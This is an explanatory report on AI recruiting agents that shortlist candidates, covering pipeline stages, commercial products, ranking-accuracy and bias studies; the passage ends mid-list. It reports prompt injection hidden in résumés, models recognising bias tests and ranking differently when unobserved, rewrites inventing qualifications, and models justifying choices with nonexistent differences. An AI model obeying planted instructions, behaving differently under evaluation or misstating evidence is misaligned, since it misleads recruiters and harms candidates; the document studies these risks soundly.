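# What an AI recruiting agent should disclose to recruiters when it shortlists candidates

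## What does a recruiter-facing AI agent do?

A recruiter-facing AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of hiring work for a recruiter and chooses its next step as it goes. The recruiter may work for the hiring company or for an outside agency. The agent reads a job brief, searches for candidates or sorts those who applied, ranks them, drafts messages to the highest-ranked and gives the recruiter a shortlist. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruiting into five stages: designing the job, sourcing candidates, screening them, interviewing, and making an offer. The agent does much of the work in the first three.

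Unlike older recruiting software, an agent chooses its next step. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review built around 40 representative works, reserves the term for systems that keep a record of the case, look things up with tools and adapt to what they find. This definition excludes a fixed chain that parses a CV, scores it and prints the score, even if every step uses a language model. Vendors use the word more loosely. The difference matters less than it may seem to a recruiter looking at twenty names, because a fixed chain can drop a good candidate in the same places as an agent. Research on plain ranking tools is therefore relevant to agents too.

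Makers of these products generally say that a human recruiter makes the final decision. How much that matters depends on whether the agent gives the recruiter enough information to notice that the shortlist is wrong and to change it. Disclosure to candidates is a separate matter. Candidates may want to know that an AI system read their application and how to contest a rejection, and some laws provide for this, but an employer could tell them all of that and still show its recruiters only scores.

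### From the brief to the shortlist

In an invented example, a hospital advertises for a data analyst, and 1,000 people apply, 400 women and 600 men. The agent's hard filters (rules that reject a candidate outright) remove 300. The agent ranks the other 700 and puts 20 on the shortlist.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | Hospital post (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the brief | Job description, recruiter's answers | Criteria, mandatory and preferred | SQL mandatory, health-sector experience preferred |
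| Finding candidates | Criteria, plus applications, databases or the web | A pool of people | 1,000 applicants |
| Hard filtering | The pool and the mandatory rules | A smaller pool | 700 remain |
| Ranking | The smaller pool | An ordered list | 700 in order, the top 20 go forward |
| Judging each candidate | Criteria and the candidate's material | A verdict and evidence for each criterion | 20 assessments |
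| Drafting outreach | Assessments and facts about the job | Messages | 20 draft invitations |
| Handover | Everything above | A shortlist to decide on | The recruiter sees 20 people |

The first step is hard because job descriptions mix real requirements with preferences and boilerplate. Zhao and Wei work through a fictional search for a senior engineer in which the location is unsettled. In a search like this, the system could turn an ambiguity or a preference into a hard exclusion without telling the recruiter. If the hospital's brief calls health-sector experience "ideal" and the agent records it as "mandatory", the agent has changed the job's requirements before looking at any applicants.

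The agent can consider people who have applied or, when the recruiter wants to approach others, search for people who have not. Different search methods miss different people. Matching exact words works well for credentials and rare technologies, while matching by meaning finds people who describe the same skill in other terms, so many systems combine the two.

Hard filters typically cover the right to work, location, salary band or a minimum credential. If a CV doesn't mention the right to work, a filter that looks for a "yes" will treat the omission as a "no", even though it isn't evidence either way.

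Ranking puts the remaining candidates in order. The method that needs the least computation scores each candidate separately, which makes scores hard to compare across candidates. A system can also compare candidates in pairs or rank a whole batch at once. When it ranks a batch, the order in which it receives the candidates can affect the ranking.

For each requirement, the judging step produces the passage in the candidate's material that supports or contradicts it, or a note that nothing does. Zhao and Wei call this criterion-level evidence. They want at least three possible verdicts (supported, contradicted, unknown) so that missing information in a CV does not count as failing a requirement. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, the manual for one applicant-tracking product, describes a very similar scheme, with verdicts of met, not met and undecided. In Zhao and Wei's model, judging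 follows ranking, so a system may produce this evidence only for candidates near the top. Ashby's tool instead checks applicants' CVs against each criterion as part of the application review itself.

### Why an early loss is final

Zhao and Wei describe the sequence as a series of shrinking sets. The search draws a pool R from everyone available, C, the hard filters reduce R to a smaller pool F, and the shortlist L comes from F. So L ⊆ F ⊆ R ⊆ C, and nobody outside F can appear in L, however good the ranking is. They write, "Errors at an early stage bound what later stages can recover."

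Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 applicants could do the job well, but the filter removes 10 of them because their CVs name a particular database product and never use the word "SQL". A perfect ranker can still fill all 20 places on the list with strong candidates from the remaining 40. The error is hard for the recruiter to see because the list is good and nothing in it shows that 10 good candidates are missing.

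Open searches can lose far more candidates. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) compares 21 sourcing systems on 691 requests for people. The best, the paper's own TalentScout, found about 24% of the relevant people, 1.9 times as many as the second-best, an autonomous web agent that found 12.6%. TalentScout's lead deserves some caution because the paper is evaluating its own system, but it is more important that even the best system missed about three quarters of the relevant people. These percentages may also be too high, because the paper counts people as relevant only if at least one of the 21 systems found them, which leaves out anyone they all missed.

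An agent can reduce this problem by searching more than once. ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*, a summary of posts by LinkedIn's engineers, describes an agent that evaluates the candidates it has found and uses the results to revise its search. A second search may well find someone the first one missed. But the agent learns only from candidates it has already retrieved, so it has little information to correct the search if the original criteria excluded a whole kind of candidate.

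### Observe, recommend, prepare, execute

Zhao and Wei use four levels to grade what an agent has permission to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. An agent with permission to observe may read the hospital's applications and pull out facts. One with permission to recommend may propose the 20 names. One with permission to prepare actions may write the invitations and hold them until the recruiter approves, and one with permission to execute actions may send them itself. Of the 40 works in their review, 27 stop at recommending, eight prepare actions and two execute them. Zhao and Wei chose the works to show the range of the field, so these counts don't show how common each level is among employers. The two that execute actions are a system that chats with candidates to obtain their contact details and an AI voice interviewer. Recruiters who used the interviewer still made the hiring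 decisions. No work in the review establishes that an AI system can safely make the final employment decision.

Commercial products do operate at the top level for some steps. Workable sells an agent that asks the recruiter for a brief, autonomously "sources, screens, engages, and validates candidates", and then delivers a scored shortlist. The agent may contact candidates before the recruiter has seen the list.

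However, the scale grades outward acts such as sending a message, so it doesn't capture the effect of leaving someone off a list. If the hospital's recruiter reads only the shortlist, an agent that is only permitted to recommend has in practice rejected 980 people, 300 by rule and 680 by rank. Zhao and Wei record authority over employment decisions separately for this sort of reason, and they include a category for decisions that a system makes partway through. Surati and colleagues, who interviewed 22 recruiting professionals, call generative AI an "invisible architect" of decisions that recruiters regard as their own.

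### What three products show their recruiters

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is the best publicly documented of these agents. HR Dive reported its worldwide release in English in September 2025, after a year with a small group of customers, and LinkedIn announced a second version at the end of September 2026. According to ByteByteGo, a supervising program passes work to specialised programs for intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach and screening. The agent proposes qualifications for the job, and the recruiter must approve them before any evaluation starts. It then shows the evidence it found for each candidate on each qualification. It also posts progress messages while it works. LeadDev's *How LinkedIn built an AI hiring agent* (2025) lists examples such as "Gathering candidates" and "Generating role and project details". These messages show the recruiter which step is running, but they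 don't help explain why a particular candidate dropped out.

The second version displays more information about candidates. According to LinkedIn, it brings together a candidate's verification status, answers to pre-screening questions, relevant work experience and information from the employer's applicant-tracking system, the database where applications are kept. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* that it also indicates how receptive a candidate might be, based on activity on the platform and past replies to messages. In LinkedIn's example of the new memory, which he quotes, a recruiter asks for a product manager, and the agent looks for one who lives near the office, works in retail and has mid-level experience, because that recruiter has hired such people before.

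Nobody stated those three criteria for this job. ByteByteGo reports that in the first version, recruiters must approve any change the agent makes to the qualifications based on their behaviour. If the same rule covers remembered preferences, the recruiter can remove them, but if the preferences affect the search without approval, they act as unwritten filters.

Hiring Assistant's permissions have also expanded. In October 2025, LeadDev described it as mostly a recommender that left real-world action to the user. Eleven months later, LinkedIn reported a median time of six minutes for the agent's pre-screening, in which it asks candidates questions and so is already taking action itself.

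Workday, which sells personnel software to large employers, offers a Recruiting Agent built on a product called HiredScore. It grades candidates against the requirements of the role and, according to Workday (2026), also finds people in the employer's own records and in "trusted talent networks". Workday's *AI Recruiting Software* shows a list of candidates ranked by grade. Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* promises "clear reasoning" and suggested next steps with each recommendation. The company is more specific about what the grade leaves out. According to Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, the system ignores the name of a candidate's university and any hobbies, keeps race and gender out of the scoring, and uses broad bands of distance, such as 0–25 miles, where an exact address might stand in for ethnicity or class. The same datasheet states that HiredScore does not automate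 employment decisions. This information is useful to a buyer, but a recruiter looking at a candidate's grade needs to know what went into it, which a list of general exclusions does not show.

The job site Indeed has a conversational agent called Talent Scout (a different product from the TalentScout in the sourcing comparison). The recruiter describes the person they want, gets a list of candidates who meet the criteria, and can invite them to apply. The agent also drafts personalised outreach. A newer Indeed product, Sourcing Assistant, searches 370 million profiles and considers related skills and recent activity as well as exact keywords, according to HR Tech Feed's *Indeed Launches AI-Powered Sourcing Assistant*.

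Marketing pages are vague about what recruiters see on screen, but a user manual for a simpler grading tool shows the kind of detail they can get. In Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025), each external applicant has a letter grade. Clicking on the grade opens a report card, where the recruiter can assign a different one. If the CV or job description is missing, an icon shows that the software could not grade the candidate. This is a simple form of abstention, which means declining to judge without enough evidence. But customers cannot change the factors behind the grade, as Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) explains, and the software adjusts its scoring by learning from which past candidates the employer advanced and which it declined. The parts of the report card that recruiters see also depend on how much of that history exists for the job.

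### How widely recruiters use them

The largest adoption figure comes from LinkedIn, which sells the product. It says over 20,000 companies used its "agentic hiring solutions" in the first year of general availability, up sharply from a small pilot group. The figure is hard to interpret because a company where one recruiter tried the agent counts the same as one that uses it for every vacancy. It also doesn't show what share of vacancies or hires involved the agent.

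Interviews suggest that dedicated agents were still uncommon among recruiters in late 2025. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiting professionals between September and December of that year. Fourteen discussed ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and only one named something described as an AI agent service. The sample is small, limited to the United States, and made up of people who already used generative AI in hiring, so it can't be used to estimate what share of recruiters use agents. The interviews also predate the 2026 releases.

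Makers' figures on results need the same care. Workday advertises a 54% increase in recruiter capacity in its HiredScore datasheet and a fivefold increase on its product page. Both may be true for different customers, so neither is a reliable average. LinkedIn reports in its announcement that recruiters are four times as likely to contact candidates found by Hiring Assistant as those found by traditional methods. This could be because the candidates are better or because recruiters accept the agent's recommendations without checking them. LinkedIn also reports that recruiters find qualified matches while reviewing 83% fewer profiles; LeadDev gave a reduction of 62% in October 2025. LinkedIn presents the reduction as time saved, but it also measures how many people recruiters no longer look at.

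Stronger evidence would come from studies that track use job by job. Zhao and Wei list one such study, at the recruitment site Jobindex, which covered 17 months and 41,390 jobs and measured adoption, engagement and task success for a tool that suggests candidates to recruiters.

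## How often does the agent rank the wrong candidate higher?

Researchers can rarely count ranking errors directly, because they need to know which candidate was actually better. An employer sees how the people it hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. Many studies therefore compare the AI's ranking with recruiters' ratings or past hires, so they count the ranking as correct when it repeats a recruiter's mistake.

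### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing the candidates. They took 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a recruiting platform, and split each into required and preferred qualifications. A language model then wrote a base résumé that met the requirements and nothing more. Removing one, two or three requirements produced a weaker candidate, and adding one, two or three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one. The stronger candidate has every relevant qualification the weaker one has, plus at least one more, so ranking them doesn't require weighing one skill against another.

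They made pairs of equals by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications and giving the copies different names or affiliations. The model under test saw both résumés in random order and could choose one or abstain, which here means calling a tie. There are two measures:

- **Criterion validity** is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the better candidate.
- **Discriminant validity** is the share of equal pairs in which the model abstained.

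Criterion validity and discriminant validity scores don't mean much alone, because a model that always abstained would score 0% on criterion validity and 100% on discriminant validity, and one that always picked at random would score 50% and 0%.

The nine models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the table gives results for seven of them. Where there is a range, one end comes from résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the other from those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

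| Model | Better candidate chosen, one extra qualification | Two extra | Three extra | Ties recognised (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |
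| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |

The best models almost always choose the better candidate when that candidate has three extra qualifications. When the candidate has only one, even GPT-5 failed to choose them in 10–17% of pairs. Castleman and colleagues suspect that differences this small are common in competitive hiring.

For the median model, 93% of these errors were abstentions, where it declared a tie even though one candidate was stronger, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with wrong choices making up 65% of its errors. Across all three sizes of difference, GPT-5 made errors in about 6.5% of pairs and chose the weaker candidate in a tenth of those, or fewer than 1% of all pairs.

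That figure holds only if the system lets the model call a tie, and many hiring systems require a definite order. If a system breaks GPT-5's ties at random, and the same mix of errors applies to pairs one qualification apart, the weaker candidate would rank higher in about 7% of those pairs. A recruiter would see one person in eleventh place and another in twelfth, with no sign that the model had called a tie.

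Some of the errors are debatable. In one published example, the extra qualification was a sentence about technical curiosity in the résumé's summary, and six of nine models rated the candidates equal, as many recruiters would. In another, most models gave no credit for a computer science degree, but equivalent practical experience also met the requirement.

However, synthetic résumés make the task easier. When the researchers built pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 0.09, or nine percentage points. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 fell from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. The researchers edited even these résumés so that they knew which candidate in each pair should rank higher. Competing candidates usually have different strengths, so this kind of test has no right answer for them. There is also no human baseline, so the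 figures don't show whether a recruiter screening 700 résumés would do better.

The wording of the model's instructions also matters. When the researchers rephrased theirs by hand, Gemma 3 12B dropped from 96% to 69% on the software jobs, while GPT-5 stayed at 94%.

Models that chose between equally qualified candidates had to justify the choice. Castleman and colleagues read a sample of the justifications and found that some described the candidates as equally qualified but then cited a difference that did not exist, such as "better formatting" in résumés formatted alike. They did not report how often this happened.

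### Tests of newer models

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied the same method to four open-weight models (which anyone can download), most of them newer than those above: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, from backend developer to orthopaedic surgeon. Fifteen specialists checked the résumés and agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average, so even experts would not score 100%.

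The order of the résumés had a large effect on the models' choices. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra by 58% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 45%. When the stronger résumé came first, these two chose it less than half the time, though some of their other answers may have been ties, which the test allowed. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last.

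Castleman and colleagues randomised the order, so their averages mix favourable and unfavourable positions. If the agent compares each pair only once, position could help or hurt an individual applicant. Running each comparison in both orders would reveal which pairs the model doesn't rank consistently, but it doubles the computation.

The bias doesn't always favor the candidates the agent read last, so a recruiter can't correct for it by distrusting them. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which is not about hiring, tested models on long lists of options and found that their picks moved towards the front as the lists grew.

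Roy and colleagues also asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, which is close to the criterion-level evidence that Zhao and Wei recommend and that some products display. All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were much worse at detecting missing ones. After the researchers removed three requirements, detection ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. If the hospital's agent used a model like MiniMax-M3, a tick beside "SQL" would be weak evidence that the candidate knows SQL.

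Scores out of 100 responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no recommendations. For the backend job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, yet the model recommended shortlisting every version every time. But scores from different models aren't comparable. The cutoff that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a vendor that swaps one model for another could change what a score of 65 means without changing anything the recruiter sees.

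Roy and colleagues did not test the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Castleman and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally did better, so these models may well make fewer plain mistakes. They may still show order effects, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of the four models at spotting missing requirements but also one of the two most affected by order.

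### Weaker rivals and changes of wording

A candidate's rank can also depend on who else is in the pool. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. In their nursing example, candidate A has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and candidate B has the reverse. Both skills are equally important for the job. Valkanova and Yordanov then add candidate C, who has two years in clinical decision-making and five in patient care. C is worse than A on both skills but better than B on patient care.

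C's presence made both models more likely to choose A, even though nobody should hire C and its presence shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. The effect appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and job, after averaging over every order of presentation. Warning the models about it did not remove it. Psychologists have documented the same bias in human recruiters. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an outdated copy of someone's CV could have the same effect as C, which is a realistic risk when an agent searches several databases and retrieves the same person twice.

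Rewording a résumé can also change the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) varied how résumés were presented while holding the candidate's competence fixed. It found that screeners that ranked candidates more accurately were not necessarily more stable when the wording changed. The models named in its results, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small and old, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

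### Applications written with AI

Applicants now often write their applications with the same models that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common and had each model they tested write new opening summaries. The model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without access to the rest of the résumé.

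With writing quality controlled for, the major models chose their own text 67 to 82 percentage points more often than human text. When there are two options, an 82-point gap means the model chose its own about 91 times in 100. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, candidates who used the evaluating model for their résumés were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or adding the votes of smaller models, cut the bias by 17–63%.

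It is less clear that models favour their own writing over other models' writing. When Xu and colleagues tested models against each other, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not consistently prefer their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data from an earlier study of bias between AI systems and found a shared preference for AI-written text, but no detectable extra preference for a model's own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers on self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the evaluators' uncertainty. A shared preference for AI-written text could still disadvantage people who write their own applications.

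The effect of the writing tool also shrinks when the screener can read the whole CV. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then made 414,000 evaluations, scoring applications from 1 to 10. When they saw both the CV and the letter, the largest preference any of them showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

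Small gaps can still move people across a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into a stronger 25 and a weaker 25 based on their CVs, then gave each half letters written by a different model. In the worst pairing of models, the mismatch pushed about two of the stronger 25 out of the top half. But about two of them lost their place even when everyone used the same model, because the letters changed the scores. The study had no human-written letters, so it can't show how people who avoid AI would fare against those who use it.

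### Invented facts and planted instructions

The errors above come from misreading accurate material, but an agent can also introduce false material before it ranks anyone. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, tested a system that rewrites a candidate's résumé for a particular job, using ten synthetic résumés with two job descriptions each. With ordinary instructions, 96.7% of the rewrites contained at least one claim that the original résumé did not support, and the rewrites averaged 6.8 such claims each. Some dropped a limiting word such as "basic", and others invented experience.

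A strict instruction to add nothing reduced the average to 0.92 unsupported claims per rewrite, but half of the rewrites still had at least one, and the share was 75% after a human check. The reviewer removed every invented identity but only about 55% of the plausible new claims, despite having a complete list of what was true. Without the strict instruction, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, produced unsupported claims in 90% of rewrites in a smaller run of 20.

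These rates don't transfer directly to recruiting agents. Takano's system was designed to improve the résumés, and an agent that summarises a CV for a recruiter is probably less prone to embellish. The direction of the errors is more worrying. Each job description contained one requirement that the candidate did not meet, and 47% of the rewrites, before the human check, claimed that the candidate met it. If the hospital's agent made the same kind of mistake in its summaries, it would tend to credit candidates with health-sector experience they lack, because the brief asked for it. That would move them up the list, and the false summary would then seem to justify their position.

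Some candidates hide text addressed to the AI screener in their résumés, where the software will read it but a person won't see it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a measurement that found such text in about 1% of résumés in one production system. At that rate, ten of the hospital's 1,000 applicants would be using it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that inserted text with no new qualifications could raise a candidate's rank and sometimes put a weaker candidate above a stronger one. It worked best among similar candidates, and the advantage faded as more of them tried it. Roy and colleagues found that clearly separating résumé text from the system's instructions greatly reduced the problem for some models, though one still followed the inserted text.

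### Where AI information improved selection

None of this shows that recruiters would do better without AI. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment that recruiters chose stronger finalists when they had a report from an AI interview (*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, earlier titled *Better Together*). The interview takes 30–40 minutes and includes a coding task for technical jobs. The report rates the candidate on each skill.

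In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers then randomly assigned them to recruiters who saw the report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated match score. A hiring manager made the final decision without knowing which group a finalist came from. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was 17.5 percentage points after weighting by job (standard error 8.5).

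The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior developer job to either the usual process or one that began with an AI interview. The difference was 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8. Each group had only 35 finalists, and by the paper's permutation test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The first experiment is stronger evidence because both groups of recruiters chose from comparable pools of people who had finished the interview.

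The benefit came from new information about the candidates. Both groups of recruiters already had an AI-generated résumé score, but it did little to separate the top candidates, many of whom had nearly the same score. Recruiters with the report chose people who had lower résumé scores but had demonstrated better skills. About 21% of those who completed the interview in the second experiment listed a required skill on their résumé but received the lowest rating for it. A ranking based on résumés would have relied on those claims. An independent developer who checked a sample of the AI's skill judgements agreed with 96% of them.

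However, 75% of the people invited to the interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. Both experiments involved junior technical jobs, where the researchers expect the interview to help most. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that runs the platform. For ranking itself, they cite Cowgill (2020), in which a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did. So a system can make many of the errors above and still improve on the process it replaces.

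### What a bare ranked list hides

Suppose the hospital's recruiter gets a ranked list of 20 candidates with their scores. Neither the list nor the CVs can show that the agent scored the 20th and 21st candidates equally, or that the two would swap places if it read the CVs in a different order. The recruiter would need to see the tie, or the result of a second run with the CVs reordered.

Missed requirements, invented experience and hidden instructions are easier to find if the recruiter compares the agent's account with the original documents. A summary without the supporting passages makes this comparison slow, and a score alone gives the recruiter nothing specific to check. Good overall accuracy doesn't show whether the agent assessed a particular candidate correctly because, as Zhao and Wei note, ranking metrics measure the order and not whether the evidence behind it is true.

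These checks cover only people on the list. If an error moves a weak analyst up to 12th place, the recruiter or an interviewer may still catch it. But Pagan and colleagues point out that a strong candidate left off the list at this stage is not reviewed again.

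## Do AI shortlists disadvantage particular groups?

Random errors by an agent make a shortlist worse without favouring any group, but errors that fall mostly on women, older people or disabled people put those groups at a disadvantage. This can happen in two ways. The model may respond to a sign of who the candidate is, such as a name. Or a filter or search term may exclude more of one group than another, even if identity does not affect the model's output. Researchers have mostly tested for the first problem, which they can study without an employer's records.

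### Identical résumés with different names

These tests adapt a method that economists use to study human employers. Researchers send out applications that are identical except for one detail, usually the name, and compare the responses. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that in one experiment with over 83,000 applications, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

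In the best-known early test of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on the same résumés and ran them through three models that search for text by meaning. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%, a result publicised in the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). These figures measure how often a group had the advantage, not how large the advantage was. The researchers describe the study in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* as a simulation of the first cut from a large set of applicants. Most later studies instead test chat models, which read a résumé and give a verdict.

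In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 chat models whether to invite candidates to a phone screen, using 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real US job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, selected candidates with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-associated names, about the same as the gap in human decisions. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are weak. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

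Newer tests also find little bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), which Zhao and Wei put at 30,384 evaluations, Pavlopoulos tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding the "culture fit" language that real employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small, although the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

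Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found much larger effects in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, which covers 29 models and 177 occupations. They compared the models with human employers in earlier field experiments:

| Otherwise identical candidates | Human employers | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more |
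| Black compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

Ten of the models had versions from before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions and social norms. That training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. An employer can't solve the problem by using the earlier version, because it gives far less weight to qualifications.

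Keita and colleagues got the opposite result for gender when they asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. The average was 1–3% higher for the male version in every test. These models are older, and the male and female versions differed in more than the name. For example, the male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was large enough to detect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

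### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the model, as the results from Gao and colleagues show, and some comes from how each study indicated a candidate's identity. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, gender and disability, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. Models may treat candidates better when their identity is stated than when it has to be inferred.

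The way a model is asked to assess candidates can create a gap between groups. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection-rate ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's) was 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could call a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the gap disappeared. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) likewise found that models preferred women's names when choosing between two candidates but came close to parity when rating résumés one at a time.

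Random variation can also look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake in an earlier draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they read this as substantial bias. But the spread of six random numbers averages about 2.25 times the difference between two, so almost all of the apparent bias was noise. After they fixed the calculation, a small effect remained in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest.

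Some tests can't detect bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one résumé under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The researchers therefore relied on a second version that hid the names among résumés of varying quality, which the models almost never described as a test. In that version, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or gender.

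A model can also look fair because it doesn't distinguish between candidates at all. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted everyone, so there was no gap between groups to measure. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models that seemed unbiased could not judge résumés, which it calls an "illusion of neutrality."

An average for a whole group can hide different results for a smaller group within it. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment in which researchers used five models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Keita and colleagues report that women got higher scores and Black men got lower ones. Castleman and colleagues mainly tested accuracy, but they also found that some models favoured Black and women candidates in certain occupations.

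All this limits what an employer can learn from a vendor's bias audit. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten audit tools on the same ten models. Eight tools detected gender bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were most biased. The direction of the bias also varied, with models mostly favouring women when a tool forced a choice and showing male stereotypes when it let them write freely. A good audit result offers some reassurance about the model, but the hospital's recruiter can't tell from it whether this search dropped a disproportionate number of women.

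### Age and disability

Most of this research is about race and gender, even though human employers seem to treat disabled and older applicants at least as badly as ethnic minorities. That comparison comes from a meta-analysis, cited by Keita and colleagues, of nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020.

Most of the results on disability suggest a penalty. Besides the 6% gap that Wang and colleagues measured, an earlier study found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after researchers added disability-related awards. Wang and colleagues think the training data may be responsible. In the one family of models whose training data is fully public, examples advocating equality for disabled people were 40% less common than examples advocating it for racial groups. Wang and colleagues also found that models marked down disabled, female and Black candidates further when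 work experience was missing from the profile. Recruiters therefore have extra reason to look at candidates the agent ranked low because their CVs were thin.

The evidence on age is weaker and doesn't clearly show a bias against older people. In *Minimal But Conditional*, the models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of this came from how the researchers had built the résumés. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put statements about older and younger workers to ten models, and all ten favoured older workers. A model that states this opinion could still rank a 58-year-old's résumé lower. Many audits don't test for age or disability. Morla and colleagues did not test age, and *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which found small gaps linked to names in a model built for screening, did not test disability.

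### Group gaps in a real hiring process

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied what happened to actual candidates at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers to employers. Its analysts turn each vacancy into filters and keywords, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and pick a shortlist from the results. The audit covers about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, and follows them through seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist.

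The overall figures look fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the records more finely:

- For full-time jobs, the shortlisting rate was 9.0% for women and 11.9% for men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs there was no disadvantage.
- For jobs paying €15,000–24,000, the ratio was 0.79. For the lowest-paid jobs it was 1.01.
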